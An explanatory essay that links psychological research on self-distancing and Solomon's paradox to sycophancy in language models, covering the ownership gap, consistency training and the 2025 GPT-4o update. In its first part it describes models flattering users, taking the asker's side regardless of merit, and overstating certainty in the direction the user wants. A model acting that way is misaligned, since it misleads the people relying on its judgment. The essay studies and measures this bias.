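# Self-distancing in human judgment and its analogues in training language models

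## The terms and the question

Self-distancing is thinking about one's own situation as an observer would, for example by using one's own name and "he" or "she" in place of "I". Psychologists study it because people often reason differently about their own problems than about a friend's. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related weakness. Their judgment of a quarrel, an opinion or an essay can change depending on whose it is. Researchers have tried retelling the problem in the third person with both people and models. They have also tried training models to give the same judgment however the problem is told.

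In a hypothetical dispute between two roommates, A washes up right after each meal and wants B to do the same, while B leaves the pans to soak overnight and finds A's standards excessive. Someone describes the dispute to an adviser and asks who is in the right. The speaker might be A, B, a friend of A's, or someone with no stake who is asking about two strangers. The facts are identical in all four tellings.

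Parts of the reply should change between tellings. An adviser can reasonably speak more gently to someone who lives with the problem than to someone who is curious about it. The practical suggestions will also differ, since A can talk to B, while A's friend can at most encourage A to do so. But whether it is acceptable to leave a pan in the sink overnight does not depend on who is asking.

In ordinary life, people leave things out of their own stories, so an adviser who has heard only A's account has good reason to wonder what B would add. This caution about missing evidence is easy to confuse with bias for or against the speaker. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, separate the two by giving both parties' accounts in full in every prompt, including one about roommates and dirty dishes.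 They swap only the labels "my side" and "their side" and, separately, the order of the accounts, in case a model favors whichever it reads first.

### Distance and ownership

The psychological vocabulary comes largely from work on how people handle painful memories. Kross (2009), in *When the Self Becomes Other*, distinguishes two perspectives. In self-immersion, a person experiences an event through their own eyes. In self-distancing, the person observes themselves from the outside. People can distance themselves through imagery, by picturing the scene as a "fly on the wall" would see it, or through language, as *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* describes. The linguistic method matters more here because it also works in text. *Self-Distancing as a Strategy to Regulate Affect and Aggressive Behavior in Athletes*, an experiment with athletes, gives the example of a participant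 named Petra, who writes "I get very angry" when immersed and "Petra gets very angry" when distanced.

Petra still knows who Petra is. Self-distancing changes the standpoint from which she considers the problem and leaves untouched the fact that the problem is hers. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, varied the two things independently. Participants thought about a partner's infidelity, either their own partner's or a friend's partner's. Within each group, some used "I" and "me" as much as possible while others used a name and third-person pronouns. So a person could consider their own trouble from a distance, or step into a friend's shoes and consider the friend's trouble from inside. (Solomon's paradox, in the title, is the finding that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.)

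The corresponding feature of a prompt is its ownership frame, the part that states or implies whose problem, opinion or work is being judged. "My side of the story", "I wrote this poem last night" and "I'm fairly sure the answer is Lyon" are all ownership frames. Rewriting a prompt can do more than self-distancing does for Petra. If "my side" becomes "Person D's side" and nothing else in the text identifies the user, the model cannot tell which side is the user's.

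When a language model judges something, the thing may belong to the user, who has brought a story, an opinion or a piece of work. It may also belong to the model, as when a user asks a chatbot to check an answer it has just given. The second situation is closer to a person judging their own case. In the first, the model is in the position of a friend or a hired adviser, with a tie to one party. Christian and Mazor accordingly compare self-serving bias in people with "user-serving" bias in models. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that people with self-serving bias are judging their own case, while models with user-serving bias are judging the user's.

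### How a model learns to answer, and to please

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous quantity of text. They split the text into tokens, which are short chunks often just a few characters long. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many rounds, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text. It is not yet a good assistant, because it may well respond to a question with more questions.

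Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to reproduce those responses.

Next comes preference training, in which people (or other models) compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. In practice, companies combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, among others.

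The last of these could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with, agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. If A asks about the dishes and rates the replies, A may well give the higher rating to the one that takes A's side. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

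Preference training may contribute less to sycophancy in general than many researchers have claimed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy is already in place after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. If they are right, responsibility shifts from users' tastes toward developers' choice of training data.

Whichever stage is responsible, the usual objectives share a limitation that Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over example pairs of a prompt *x* and a response *y*, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average of a reward that depends on *x* and *y*. Both score one response to one prompt at a time. A reply that takes A's side when A asks and a reply that takes B's side when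 B asks can each get the highest score, because neither objective has a term for whether the two replies contradict each other.

### Verdict and tone

A verdict is the substance of a judgment, such as who is at fault, whether a claim is true, or how good a poem is. Tone is how the judgment is expressed. An adviser can sympathize with A in tone while giving a verdict in favor of B, the roommate: "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you're fed up. But soaking a pan overnight is pretty normal, and I think your roommate is right about this one."

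OpenAI draws roughly this line in its Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave. Under the spec, the factual content of an answer to an objective question should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The assistant may empathize with the user's reasons for holding a view, but may not change its stance solely to agree. When users bring their own work, it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise.

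A verdict includes its degree of confidence, so "probably justified" and "plainly justified" are different verdicts. In a conversation from *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy that tries not to penalize empathy, a user has changed the locks on a man suspected of secret dealing and sent warnings about him to three contacts. The user demands that the model call this proportionate. In its first reply, the model agrees without qualification and treats the suspicion as established. Under the test's rules, the reply fails because it is more certain than the evidence allows, in the direction the user wanted, rather than because it is blunt.

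With that distinction in place, the requirement on the roommate case can be exact. Let *x* be a case with all its facts, *o* the owner that the prompt names, and *f*(*x*, *o*) the verdict. Framing invariance with respect to ownership means that for any two owners *o* and *o′*,

*f*(*x*, *o*) = *f*(*x*, *o′*).

This is an instance of the general condition *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) in Pres and colleagues, where *g* is any change to the input that ought to make no difference. Here *g* swaps the owner. The equation does not constrain tone. Because models generate words partly at random, *f* is best understood for them as a probability for each possible verdict, and the equation requires those probabilities to match.

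The "same" answer can mean the same word or the same verdict. Christian and Mazor ask the model to answer with one word, "You" or "Them". If it answers "You" both when A is the user and when B is, it has reversed its verdict. A model that judges the dishes on their merits has to change its word when the labels are swapped. Rewarding matching words would therefore teach the model to always side with the user or always side against the user, so training for consistent verdicts first has to translate "you" and "them" back into A and B.

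### The ownership gap

How far a model departs from invariance on a given case can be put in one number, the ownership gap:

gap = P(side with A | user is A) − P(side with A | user is B).

Suppose a model sides with A in 82% of its replies when the user is A, and in 35% when the user is B. The gap is 0.82 − 0.35 = 0.47. The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored which person was the user, 1 for one that always sided with the user, and −1 for one that always sided against the user.

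Both versions of the case are necessary because the 82% alone could simply reflect A having the better argument. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to opinions. If a model agrees with a user that books are better than movies, we can test whether it is echoing the user by having another user assert the opposite. Averaging the two figures balances out the ownership labels. In the roommate case, the average is 0.585, a mild lean toward A.

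The version about two strangers provides a baseline. If the model sides with A 60% of the time when neither party is the user, then a user gains 22 points by being A and 25 by being B, which add up to the 47.

Other measures put the same comparison on a different scale. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) uses the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between a model's rate of agreement with a position when the user nudges toward it and its rate when the user nudges away. For the roommate figures, this is log(0.82/0.35), or about 0.37. Rates of 0.12 and 0.05 would give nearly the same score, 0.38, though the gap is only 0.07. Christian and Mazor use differences in log-odds, which gives about 2.1 for the roommate case. Numbers from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

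Bhalla and Gligorić also state that the comparison must hold the evidence fixed. A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied new evidence is behaving rationally, while one that changes its answer only because the user sounds certain is yielding to social pressure. If B's version of the story mentions that the pans had burnt-on food and A's does not, a difference between the verdicts is not evidence of an ownership effect.

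The average gap over many cases can mislead. If, in a second dispute about a loan between siblings, the model sides with A 30% of the time when the user is A and 77% when the user is B, its gap is −0.47, meaning it leans against the user. The mean gap over the two disputes is then exactly zero, even though the answer in both depends heavily on who asked. Christian and Mazor rightly insist on this point, since an unfairly kind verdict for a roommate does not compensate a sibling who gets an unfairly harsh one.

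The natural fix is to average the absolute gaps, which gives 0.47 here. But chance can inflate this figure. With only 20 sampled replies per version, a perfectly invariant model that was evenly split on every case would still show an average absolute gap of around 0.13. Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities can avoid this problem by reading them directly.

### What closing the gap would and would not settle

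Can training remove the ownership gap, and would removing it improve the model's judgment? The obvious way to remove it is consistency training, which trains a model to respond alike to different versions of the same input. Even if that works, the model's judgment may be no better. A model has a gap of zero if it sides with A nine times in ten whoever is asking, even when B is plainly right, or if it chooses sides at random. Pres and colleagues, who favor training for consistency, warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict.

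Not every effect of ownership is a defect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models, distinguishes the people Claude acts for, including users, from third parties whose interests it should still weigh. On that view, Claude may help A draft a firm note about the dishes without also making B's case, because A asked for help. But it may not tell A that B is in the wrong just because A is the one asking. The dishes are an easy case because who is asking doesn't affect who is right. In cases where it does, a model trained to ignore who is asking would be consistent but would judge worse.

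## How third-person reflection changes people's thinking

Most research on third-person reflection has measured whether it makes people less upset. Far fewer experiments have tested whether it makes them better judges. These are separate effects, but they are easy to confuse because someone who is less angry at a roommate also seems likely to be fairer to the roommate.

### A typical experiment

Studies typically begin by asking participants to recall a bad experience. In the anger experiments that Kross, Özlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel reported in *When asking "why" does not hurt* (2005), participants recalled a quarrel or other encounter that had made them furious. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an immersed or distanced perspective. According to Jones (2020), in *Self-Talk and Self-Esteem*, the immersed group is usually told to replay the event as if it were happening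 again, while the distanced group is told to watch it happen to a distant version of themselves. Both groups try to understand why they felt as they did.

Participants next rate how strongly they relived the feelings and write down what went through their minds. Coders search these essays for two kinds of statement, which Kross calls recounting and reconstruing. Recounting describes what happened and how it felt, while reconstruing shows some insight or closure, as in "I understand why the fight happened". If A, the roommate who washes up after every meal, wrote "I came down, the pan was still there, and I lost it", that would be recounting, while "B was working nights that week and probably never noticed" would be reconstruing. In the anger experiments, the distanced group relived the feelings less strongly, recounted less and reconstrued more.

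The question people asked themselves mattered too. Kross, Ayduk and Mischel told some participants to focus on what they had felt and others on why they had felt it. As predicted, asking "why" from a distance let people think about their anger without fully feeling it again. The researchers replicated the result in a second experiment, where it held whether or not the conflict had since been resolved.

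The immersed group is an imperfect baseline because its members are told to relive something painful. A difference between the groups could therefore mean that immersion hurts rather than that distance helps. Some experiments include a third group that gets no instructions. Before a speech task, people who had distanced themselves found the speech less threatening than did people in either the immersed group or the uninstructed group. Kross also notes that people usually recall upsetting events through their own eyes, so immersion is close to what they would do unprompted.

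The benefit seems to outlast the session. Kross and Ayduk had participants recall a depressing memory and then immerse themselves in it, distance themselves from it or distract themselves. Distancing and distraction worked equally well that day. Participants returned one day later in one study and seven days later in another, and thought about the same memory without instructions. The distanced group was the least upset and reported the fewest recurring thoughts about the event between sessions. In a separate experiment on anger, blood pressure rose less in the distanced group, both during the task and during recovery.

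People who step back without being told to also tend to be calmer, and in one study they were still calmer about six weeks later. This is weaker evidence that stepping back calms people, because those who are less upset to begin with may find it easier to step back.

### Using one's own name

In Jones's example of distanced self-talk, the linguistic method of self-distancing, a participant named Jane asks herself "Why did Jane feel this way?" instead of "Why did I feel this way?" Researchers often allow "you" as well, so "third-person self-talk" is a slightly loose name for self-talk that avoids "I".

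Kross and colleagues tested this under social pressure in *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism* (2014), which reports seven studies with 585 participants. In two of the studies, avoiding "I" made people feel more distant from an event. In two more, participants prepared either to make a good first impression on someone or to speak in public. Those who avoided "I" were less distressed, and raters judged that they performed better. They also brooded less after the speech. In two further studies, people who avoided "I" saw upcoming stressors more as challenges (demands they could meet) than as threats. The seventh study, a meta-analysis that statistically combined results from several studies, found no sign that the benefits depended on how socially anxious a person was. The six experiments averaged just under 100 people each. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size reliably detects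 only an effect of medium size or larger.

Moser, Dougherty and colleagues (2017), in *Third-person self-talk facilitates emotion regulation without engaging cognitive control*, looked for the effect in brain activity. In their first study, students viewed 60 disturbing and 60 neutral pictures while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). In one block they asked themselves "what am I feeling right now?", and in the other they replaced "I" with their own name. The researchers measured the late positive potential, a slow electrical response that is larger for emotionally arousing pictures. They had usable recordings from 29 of the 37 students. When the students used "I", the response was larger for disturbing pictures than for neutral ones. When they used their names, the responses to the two kinds of picture did not differ significantly. The difference between the conditions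 was 0.82 standard deviations (*p* = 0.03), which is not overwhelming evidence. Moser and colleagues write in their abstract that the reduction came within the first second, but their analysis shows no difference in that second and a difference from one to six seconds.

The second study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Fifty people each supplied eight intensely distressing memories about eleven days before the scan. In the scanner, they saw a short cue for a memory, such as "rejected by Marc", and reflected on it for 15 seconds using either "I" or their name. Their ratings on a five-point scale of negative feeling averaged 3.82 with "I" and 3.24 with their name (*d* = 1.01). Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about oneself, was also lower when they used their name. Activity in the amygdala, which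 is associated with emotional reactions, did not change.

Moser and colleagues conclude that self-talk calms people with relatively little effort, because neither study found more activity in the brain signals that accompany deliberate control. But a study with 29 participants could easily miss a modest increase. *An event-related potential investigation of distanced self-talk* (2022) directly replicated the EEG study with 67 participants. Researchers randomly assigned them to self-talk or to detached reappraisal, a well-studied strategy for regulating emotion. Self-talk again reduced the emotional response without raising the control signal. Reappraisal did not raise the control signal either, although earlier studies had found that it does. The measure may have missed the effort of reappraisal, in which case the lack of an increase during self-talk is only weak evidence that self-talk is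 effortless.

### Why it might work

Kross and Ayduk propose that self-distancing makes people feel better because they go over the painful details less and find new meaning in the event more. Mediation analyses, which test whether a change in one measure statistically accounts for a change in another, are consistent with this explanation. *The Effect of Self-Distancing on Adaptive Versus Maladaptive Self-Reflection in Children* (Kross, Duckworth and colleagues, 2011) reports the same shift in thinking among fifth-graders. However, participants in the original anger study rated their feelings before they described their thoughts, so feeling calmer might have led them to write calmer essays. Random assignment shows that the perspective changed both feelings and thoughts, but it doesn't show which change caused the other.

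Work on mental imagery supports at least the claim that self-distancing reduces reliving. According to Progress Focused's *Self-distancing helps you reflect on stressful past and future events* (2020), White and colleagues asked 2,344 people to think about an event they feared, and the distanced group's less vivid imagery explained its lower anxiety. Kucuktas and St. Jacques (2024) reviewed studies in which people change viewpoint while remembering. Switching from one's own eyes to an observer's view reduces the emotion in a memory, but switching back does not restore it. This suggests that emotion depends on more than a person's current viewpoint. Perhaps detail fades in the observer's view and does not return when the person switches back.

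A second explanation comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about whatever is distant in time, space, likelihood or social closeness. For example, people think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of love, but when the wedding is tomorrow they think about what to wear. On this account, Jane finds a quarrel less upsetting when she thinks of it as "Jane's" instead of "my" quarrel because she sees it in broader terms.

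This explanation has fared badly in replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between distance and abstraction in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. A questionnaire measured abstraction by whether people described actions by their purpose or by their concrete steps. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. Social distance, the kind closest to self-distancing, appeared to make people *less* abstract (−0.27), but the effect was only 0.006 once the analysis accounted for some answers being more pleasant than others. A conference presentation, SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), described attempts to repeat 20 published studies with 6,513 participants,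 and 19 of those attempts failed.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to Calderon and colleagues, defends the theory by citing recent large, preregistered experiments that did find the effect. But even if distance makes thought more abstract, abstraction does not seem to calm people much. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction*, a pair of meta-analyses, found that creating distance reduced emotion by 0.52 standard deviations on average, while making people think abstractly reduced basic emotions by only 0.2 and did not significantly change self-conscious ones. None of this contradicts the essay findings. Although Kross's group also describes reconstruing as "abstract", realizing why a friend lost his temper is quite different from preferring general descriptions of everyday actions.

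Moser and colleagues favor a third explanation. We use names almost exclusively for other people, so "Jane" may cue Jane to take the stance she would take toward someone else. The reduced activity in the medial prefrontal cortex fits this explanation. But Kross describes an earlier fMRI study in which participants treated their feelings as mental events separate from themselves, without using their own names, and activity in the same region was also lower than during immersion. The brain data therefore cannot show that names have a special effect.

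A meta-analysis of 48 studies found stronger effects when people combined visual distance with putting their thoughts into words than when they only pictured the event from outside or only changed pronouns. This favors the explanation that self-distancing helps people reconstrue the event over the explanation that using their own name is enough to shift their stance. If a name were enough, the pronoun studies should have found effects at least as strong. However, the studies also differed in other ways, so a single experiment that randomly assigned people to each method would be more convincing. For now, the best-supported account is that people relive the event less and reconstrue it more, while the abstraction account has the weakest support.

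### How large the effect is

The same meta-analysis found an average reduction in emotional response of 0.26 standard deviations across its 102 effect sizes (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36). Murdoch, Chapman and colleagues combined 25 experiments with 2,397 participants in *The effectiveness of self-distanced versus self-immersed reflections among adults*, which covers only adults reflecting on past stressful events. They found an advantage of 0.19 for self-distancing, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.33, but had concerns about the quality of the evidence. The figure of 0.52 above is higher partly because it covers many other ways of creating distance.

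An effect of 0.26 is small. A randomly chosen distanced participant would be calmer than a randomly chosen immersed one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if distancing had no effect. The effect of 1.01 in the fMRI study is about four times as large, but it is not typical, and the study's design helps explain its size. Each participant rated several memories, and averaging those ratings reduces noise that would shrink the standardized effect. Participants also alternated between "I" and their names, rating their feelings each time, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

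Distancing has no clear advantage over reinterpretation, in which people change the meaning they give to a situation without stepping back from it. In the review *Unpacking reappraisal*, both reduced negative feeling. The estimated effect of distancing was slightly larger, but the difference was not significant, and the effect of distancing varied more from study to study.

Several experiments have found that taking a third-person perspective did not help, or made people feel worse. *The Impact of Perspective Change As a Cognitive Reappraisal Strategy on Affect* covers six studies of anger. The third-person perspective worked better in five, but in the sixth, by Wimalaweera and Moulds, asking "why" from a distance made people angrier. Ayduk and Kross later reanalyzed that study and argued that distance had helped. In an experiment with 355 people writing about a conflict, distanced writing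 increased positive feelings but did not reduce negative ones. Jones ran four experiments with 2,301 participants to test whether self-talk improves self-esteem. Self-esteem rose on an implicit measure in the first experiment but not in the second, and there was no significant effect overall. Distancing may improve how people feel about an event without improving their self-esteem.

Physical pain is another apparent limit. Gunnarsson and Agerström (2024), in *Pain From a Distance*, had 292 people hold a hand in water at 1°C for as long as they could. Some silently read sentences about "my pain", while others read the same sentences with their own first name. Reading their name did not significantly change how long they lasted, how much it hurt or how worried they felt. But with 73 people per group, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect size of 0.26. Participants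 also read fixed sentences about nerve signals instead of working out why they felt as they did, which left them little to reinterpret.

It is harder to say which people the method doesn't help. The meta-analysis of 48 studies found similar effects across ages, cultures and levels of emotional vulnerability. *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation*, a report of two large experiments, also found benefits for emotionally vulnerable people, and for both mild and intense experiences. But these findings may not apply to people in treatment for depression, since vulnerability was measured by questionnaire. All six of the anger studies also recruited people from outside clinics. Cui and Ishii (2025) note in *Research on self-distancing*, a review of cultural research, that cultures differ in how easily people distance themselves, for reasons that are still unclear.

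The type of emotion may matter more than the type of person. In the pair of meta-analyses on distance and abstraction, distance reduced basic emotions such as anger by 0.64 but self-conscious emotions such as guilt by only 0.29. This suggests that distance would reduce A's anger about the pan more than any guilt B feels about it.

### Feeling calmer and judging better

The fifth-graders who thought about a quarrel from a distance also blamed the other person less. Their judgment changed as well as their mood, but this may not be an improvement, because researchers who hear only one side of a quarrel cannot tell how much blame the other person deserved. Suppose B promised to clean the kitchen before A's parents arrived and then forgot. Looking back from a distance might calm A but also lead A to decide, wrongly, that nobody was at fault.

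The better speeches in the 2014 studies don't settle whether third-person reflection improves judgment. Nerves can spoil a speech even when the speaker knows exactly what to say, so people may speak better under stress without judging anything better.

*It Happened to a Friend of Mine* measured directly whether perspective affects women's willingness to recognize an ambiguous sexual encounter as assault. It did when the encounter was hypothetical. But when 378 young British women wrote about their own worst sexual experience, those who wrote in the third person evaluated it no differently from those who wrote in the first. A woman may have decided long ago what to call something that happened to her, and changing the pronoun may not be enough to make her reconsider. If so, experiments with imagined problems could overstate how much self-distancing changes people's judgment of real ones.

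Clearer thinking is also not necessarily more impartial. *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* links the technique to decisions that better serve the person making them. Thinking in the third person, A might realize the pan is trivial, or work out how to get B to do more of the washing up.

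## Solomon's paradox and training people to reason more wisely

To test whether stepping back improves judgment, several psychologists have scored people on wise reasoning, a set of habits that includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeking compromise, considering others' views and expecting change. The score depends on how people think about a problem, not on whose side they take.

### Scoring wise reasoning

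One method is to have people write or talk about a problem and have raters look for these habits. Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, scored each habit from 1 to 5. An essay gets a 1 if the habit never appears, a 2 if it appears once in passing, and a 4 or 5 if it is developed in depth. If A writes "maybe B had a bad week" about the unwashed pan, that is a passing mention of B's perspective. A would score higher by working out what the week had been like for B. The raters did not know which instructions each writer had received.

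The other method is a questionnaire. In 2014, Grossmann and Kross asked participants, "How important is it for you to try to search for compromise?" and how much they had considered the perspectives of the other people involved. Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). To measure humility, the researchers asked how important it was to have more information about the circumstances. To measure expectation of change, they asked participants to list the ways events might unfold, and judges counted about three per participant on average.

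Many later studies use the 21-item Situated Wise Reasoning Scale from *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2018). The scale adds a fifth habit, viewing the conflict as an uninvolved observer would, which is nearly the definition of self-distancing. Scoring people on this habit after telling them to distance themselves would partly test whether they had followed instructions. The distancing experiments described below leave it out. Brienza and colleagues also found that the same person's scores were only modestly consistent across situations, so it makes sense to ask which situations bring out wise reasoning.

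### A job search and an election

*Boosting wisdom* (Kross and Grossmann, 2012) reports the first two experiments on whether distance makes people reason more wisely. The first took place during a recession, with 57 college seniors and recent graduates who could not find a job. Each told an interviewer how the economy would affect their career. Half imagined events unfolding before their own eyes, and half imagined them as a distant observer would. Raters scored the transcripts for humility and for expecting change. The distanced group scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on both.

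The second experiment, run in the three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, included 54 students with strong political views, nearly all of them liberal. They predicted how issues they cared about would develop if the other side's candidate won. The immersed group reasoned as US citizens living in the United States, while the distanced group reasoned as citizens of Iceland living in Iceland. This time the distanced group scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher. They also described their politics as less extreme afterward. Eight of the 25 distanced students signed up for a bipartisan discussion group, compared with three of the 29 immersed students, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .059).

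Distancing did not change people's mood in either experiment. This is evidence that third-person reflection can affect reasoning without first making people calmer, although a single happiness rating could miss a small change in emotion.

The Icelandic perspective makes the second result harder to interpret. An Icelander has less at stake in an American election, so the instruction changed both the student's standpoint and whose problem it was. An Icelander would also probably know less about American politics. A student who said "I can't really tell what Congress will do" may have been portraying an Icelander accurately rather than becoming more humble.

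### One's own partner and a friend's

In their 2014 paper, Grossmann and Kross separated the effect of whose problem it is from the effect of the perspective a person takes on it. Study 1 recruited 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. Fifty-one imagined their own partner confessing to sex with a close friend, and the other 53 imagined their best friend's partner making the same confession to the best friend. All then thought about how the relationship would develop and answered the wise-reasoning questions.

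Students who thought about a friend scored much higher than those who thought about themselves. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside, was .25, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. A randomly chosen student thinking about a friend would outscore one thinking about themselves nearly 80% of the time.

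Study 2 used the same scenario with 120 students and also assigned each a first-person or third-person perspective. Study 3 repeated this design online with 469 American adults, 267 aged 20 to 40 and 202 aged 60 to 80. Because infidelity might mean less to older participants, the researchers replaced it with a betrayal involving friends or family.

In Study 3, older and younger adults scored nearly the same in wise reasoning, both on their own problems and on those of people close to them, and Solomon's paradox was similar in size in both groups. Earlier research had found that older Americans reason more wisely than younger ones about conflicts between strangers. Grossmann and Kross suggest that people stop drawing on general experience once they have details of a particular case.

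In Studies 2 and 3, people reasoned more wisely about their own problem when they distanced themselves from it. The difference was significant in both studies, but the effect was smaller in Study 3 (*p* = .009, partial η² = .015) than in Study 2 (*p* = .007, partial η² = .06).

### Whether distancing eliminates the difference

The paper's subtitle claims that self-distancing "eliminates" the asymmetry between self and other. To test this, Grossmann and Kross compared people who had distanced themselves from their own problem with everyone who had thought about a friend's problem. They combined the two friend groups because some people naturally imagine themselves in a friend's place while others keep their distance. The difference was not significant in Study 2 and was marginal in Study 3 (*p* = .071), where wise-reasoning scores were still higher for friends' problems.

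A nonsignificant difference does not show that two groups are equal, since a study may be too small to detect a difference. Grossmann and Kross also pooled the student sample with the younger and older adults. The estimated remaining difference was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. Its upper limit exceeds the whole effect in Study 1. To establish equality, researchers would have to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the entire interval falls within it.

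The table shows how far each group scored above people immersed in their own problem, in standard deviations. The first row uses group averages from Study 2, which Frank and MacDonald (2018) reanalyzed from the shared data. They needed help from Grossmann and Kross to identify one variable and to account for five participants with missing answers, and they could recover some of the statistics only by running the original analysis code, but the group averages matched the original results. The second row is an estimate from the tests reported for Study 3, assuming the four groups were about equal in size.

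| | Own problem, distanced | Friend's problem, immersed | Friend's problem, distanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (students) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Study 3 (adults) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

In both studies, people who stepped back from their own problem scored about as well as people who put themselves in a friend's shoes. So someone who wants to reason about their own problem roughly as well as they would about a friend's has some reason to try thinking about it in the third person.

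The results don't show that it stops mattering whose problem it is, which would require people to reason equally well about their own problem and a friend's *from the same standpoint*. In Study 2, the advantage for a friend's problem was 0.78 when people were immersed and 0.20 when they were distanced. That reduction looks large, but the planned comparisons did not test it directly, and a rough calculation from the averages and group sizes gives a *p*-value of about .1. In Study 3, the advantage was about 0.37 when people were immersed and 0.40 when they were distanced, so distancing seems to have helped with both kinds of problem without narrowing the gap.

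### What a higher score means

These betrayals were imaginary, so someone picturing a partner's confession may feel hurt but does not have to decide that night whether to move out. The scenarios' advantage over real conflicts is that the events are the same whoever they happen to.

The ratings are also self-reports. People may say they considered everyone's perspective because it sounds good, or because they mistakenly believe they did. Studies 2 and 3 did include a more direct measure of humility, which asked participants how certain they were of their earlier answers. In Study 3 this item was essentially unrelated to the others, and Grossmann and Kross dropped it. The remaining humility item asked only how much people wanted more information.

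Another problem with that item is that most people know less about a friend's relationship than about their own. Someone who hears about a friend's quarrel over dishes has good reason to want more information, but may want less about their own quarrel because they were there. Part of the difference in humility could therefore come from people accurately recognizing how much they know.

Compromise is not always wise. One item in Study 2 asked whether a person should generally put the relationship's well-being above their own interests. A student who would calmly leave an unfaithful partner, for good reasons, would score lower on this item than one who would stay at any cost. People may also find it easier to recommend compromise when a friend would have to live with it. This difference between advising and deciding affects many other judgments.

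These scenarios have no correct answers to check the scores against. In the roommate case, A could admit to not knowing B's reasons, imagine B's side, expect things to improve, propose a compromise, and still unfairly blame B. Brienza and colleagues offer some evidence that the habits are related to fairness. People who scored higher on their scale were more balanced in attributing the causes of a conflict to themselves and the other party. Yet the scores appeared unrelated to several measures of bias, including the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. This eases the worry that self-deception inflates the scores, but it gives little support to the idea that high scorers are generally less biased.

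### Replications and cultural differences

Solomon's paradox appears with real conflicts. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, asked 267 students to describe either a troubled relationship of their own or one of a close friend's. The students then rated how useful various strategies, such as "considering whether a compromise is possible", would be for resolving it. Ratings averaged 3.99 out of 5 for friends' conflicts and 3.70 for their own, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is less than half the effect in the original Study 1.

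In a second study, Huynh and colleagues had 356 American adults rate strategies for both their own conflicts and a friend's. The difference appeared for only two of the five habits, intellectual humility and taking an outsider's view. Ratings for considering other people's perspectives were nearly identical (3.90 for one's own conflict and 3.91 for a friend's). Because participants answered both sets of questions, they could have noticed the comparison and tried to be consistent. The ratings also measure how useful people think a strategy is, not whether they use it, and people may know they ought to see the other side without doing so.

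Huynh and colleagues tested whether the paradox applies to everyone. In their first study, students who cared most about pursuing ideals and contributing to others reasoned about as wisely about their own conflicts as about their friends'. The second study showed the same pattern, but it was not significant (*p* = .067), as a published correction acknowledges.

Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six papers and dissertations. On average, people reasoned more wisely about others' conflicts than about their own, by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). With an effect of that size, someone thinking about another person's conflict would outscore someone thinking about their own about 59% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, however. Smaller samples produced an average effect of 0.48, compared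 with 0.22 for larger ones, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Lin and colleagues did not test for publication bias because they had so few studies. All six sources also came from researchers at Grossmann's university, Waterloo, or from Wang and others in Nanjing, so the field still needs more independent tests.

The effect was larger with the 2014 questions than with the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2014 questions included a count by outside judges, while the scale relied entirely on self-ratings. They suggest that people may be subject to Solomon's paradox when they judge their own wisdom. This is plausible, but most of the 2014 questions were self-ratings too, and the studies differed in other ways.

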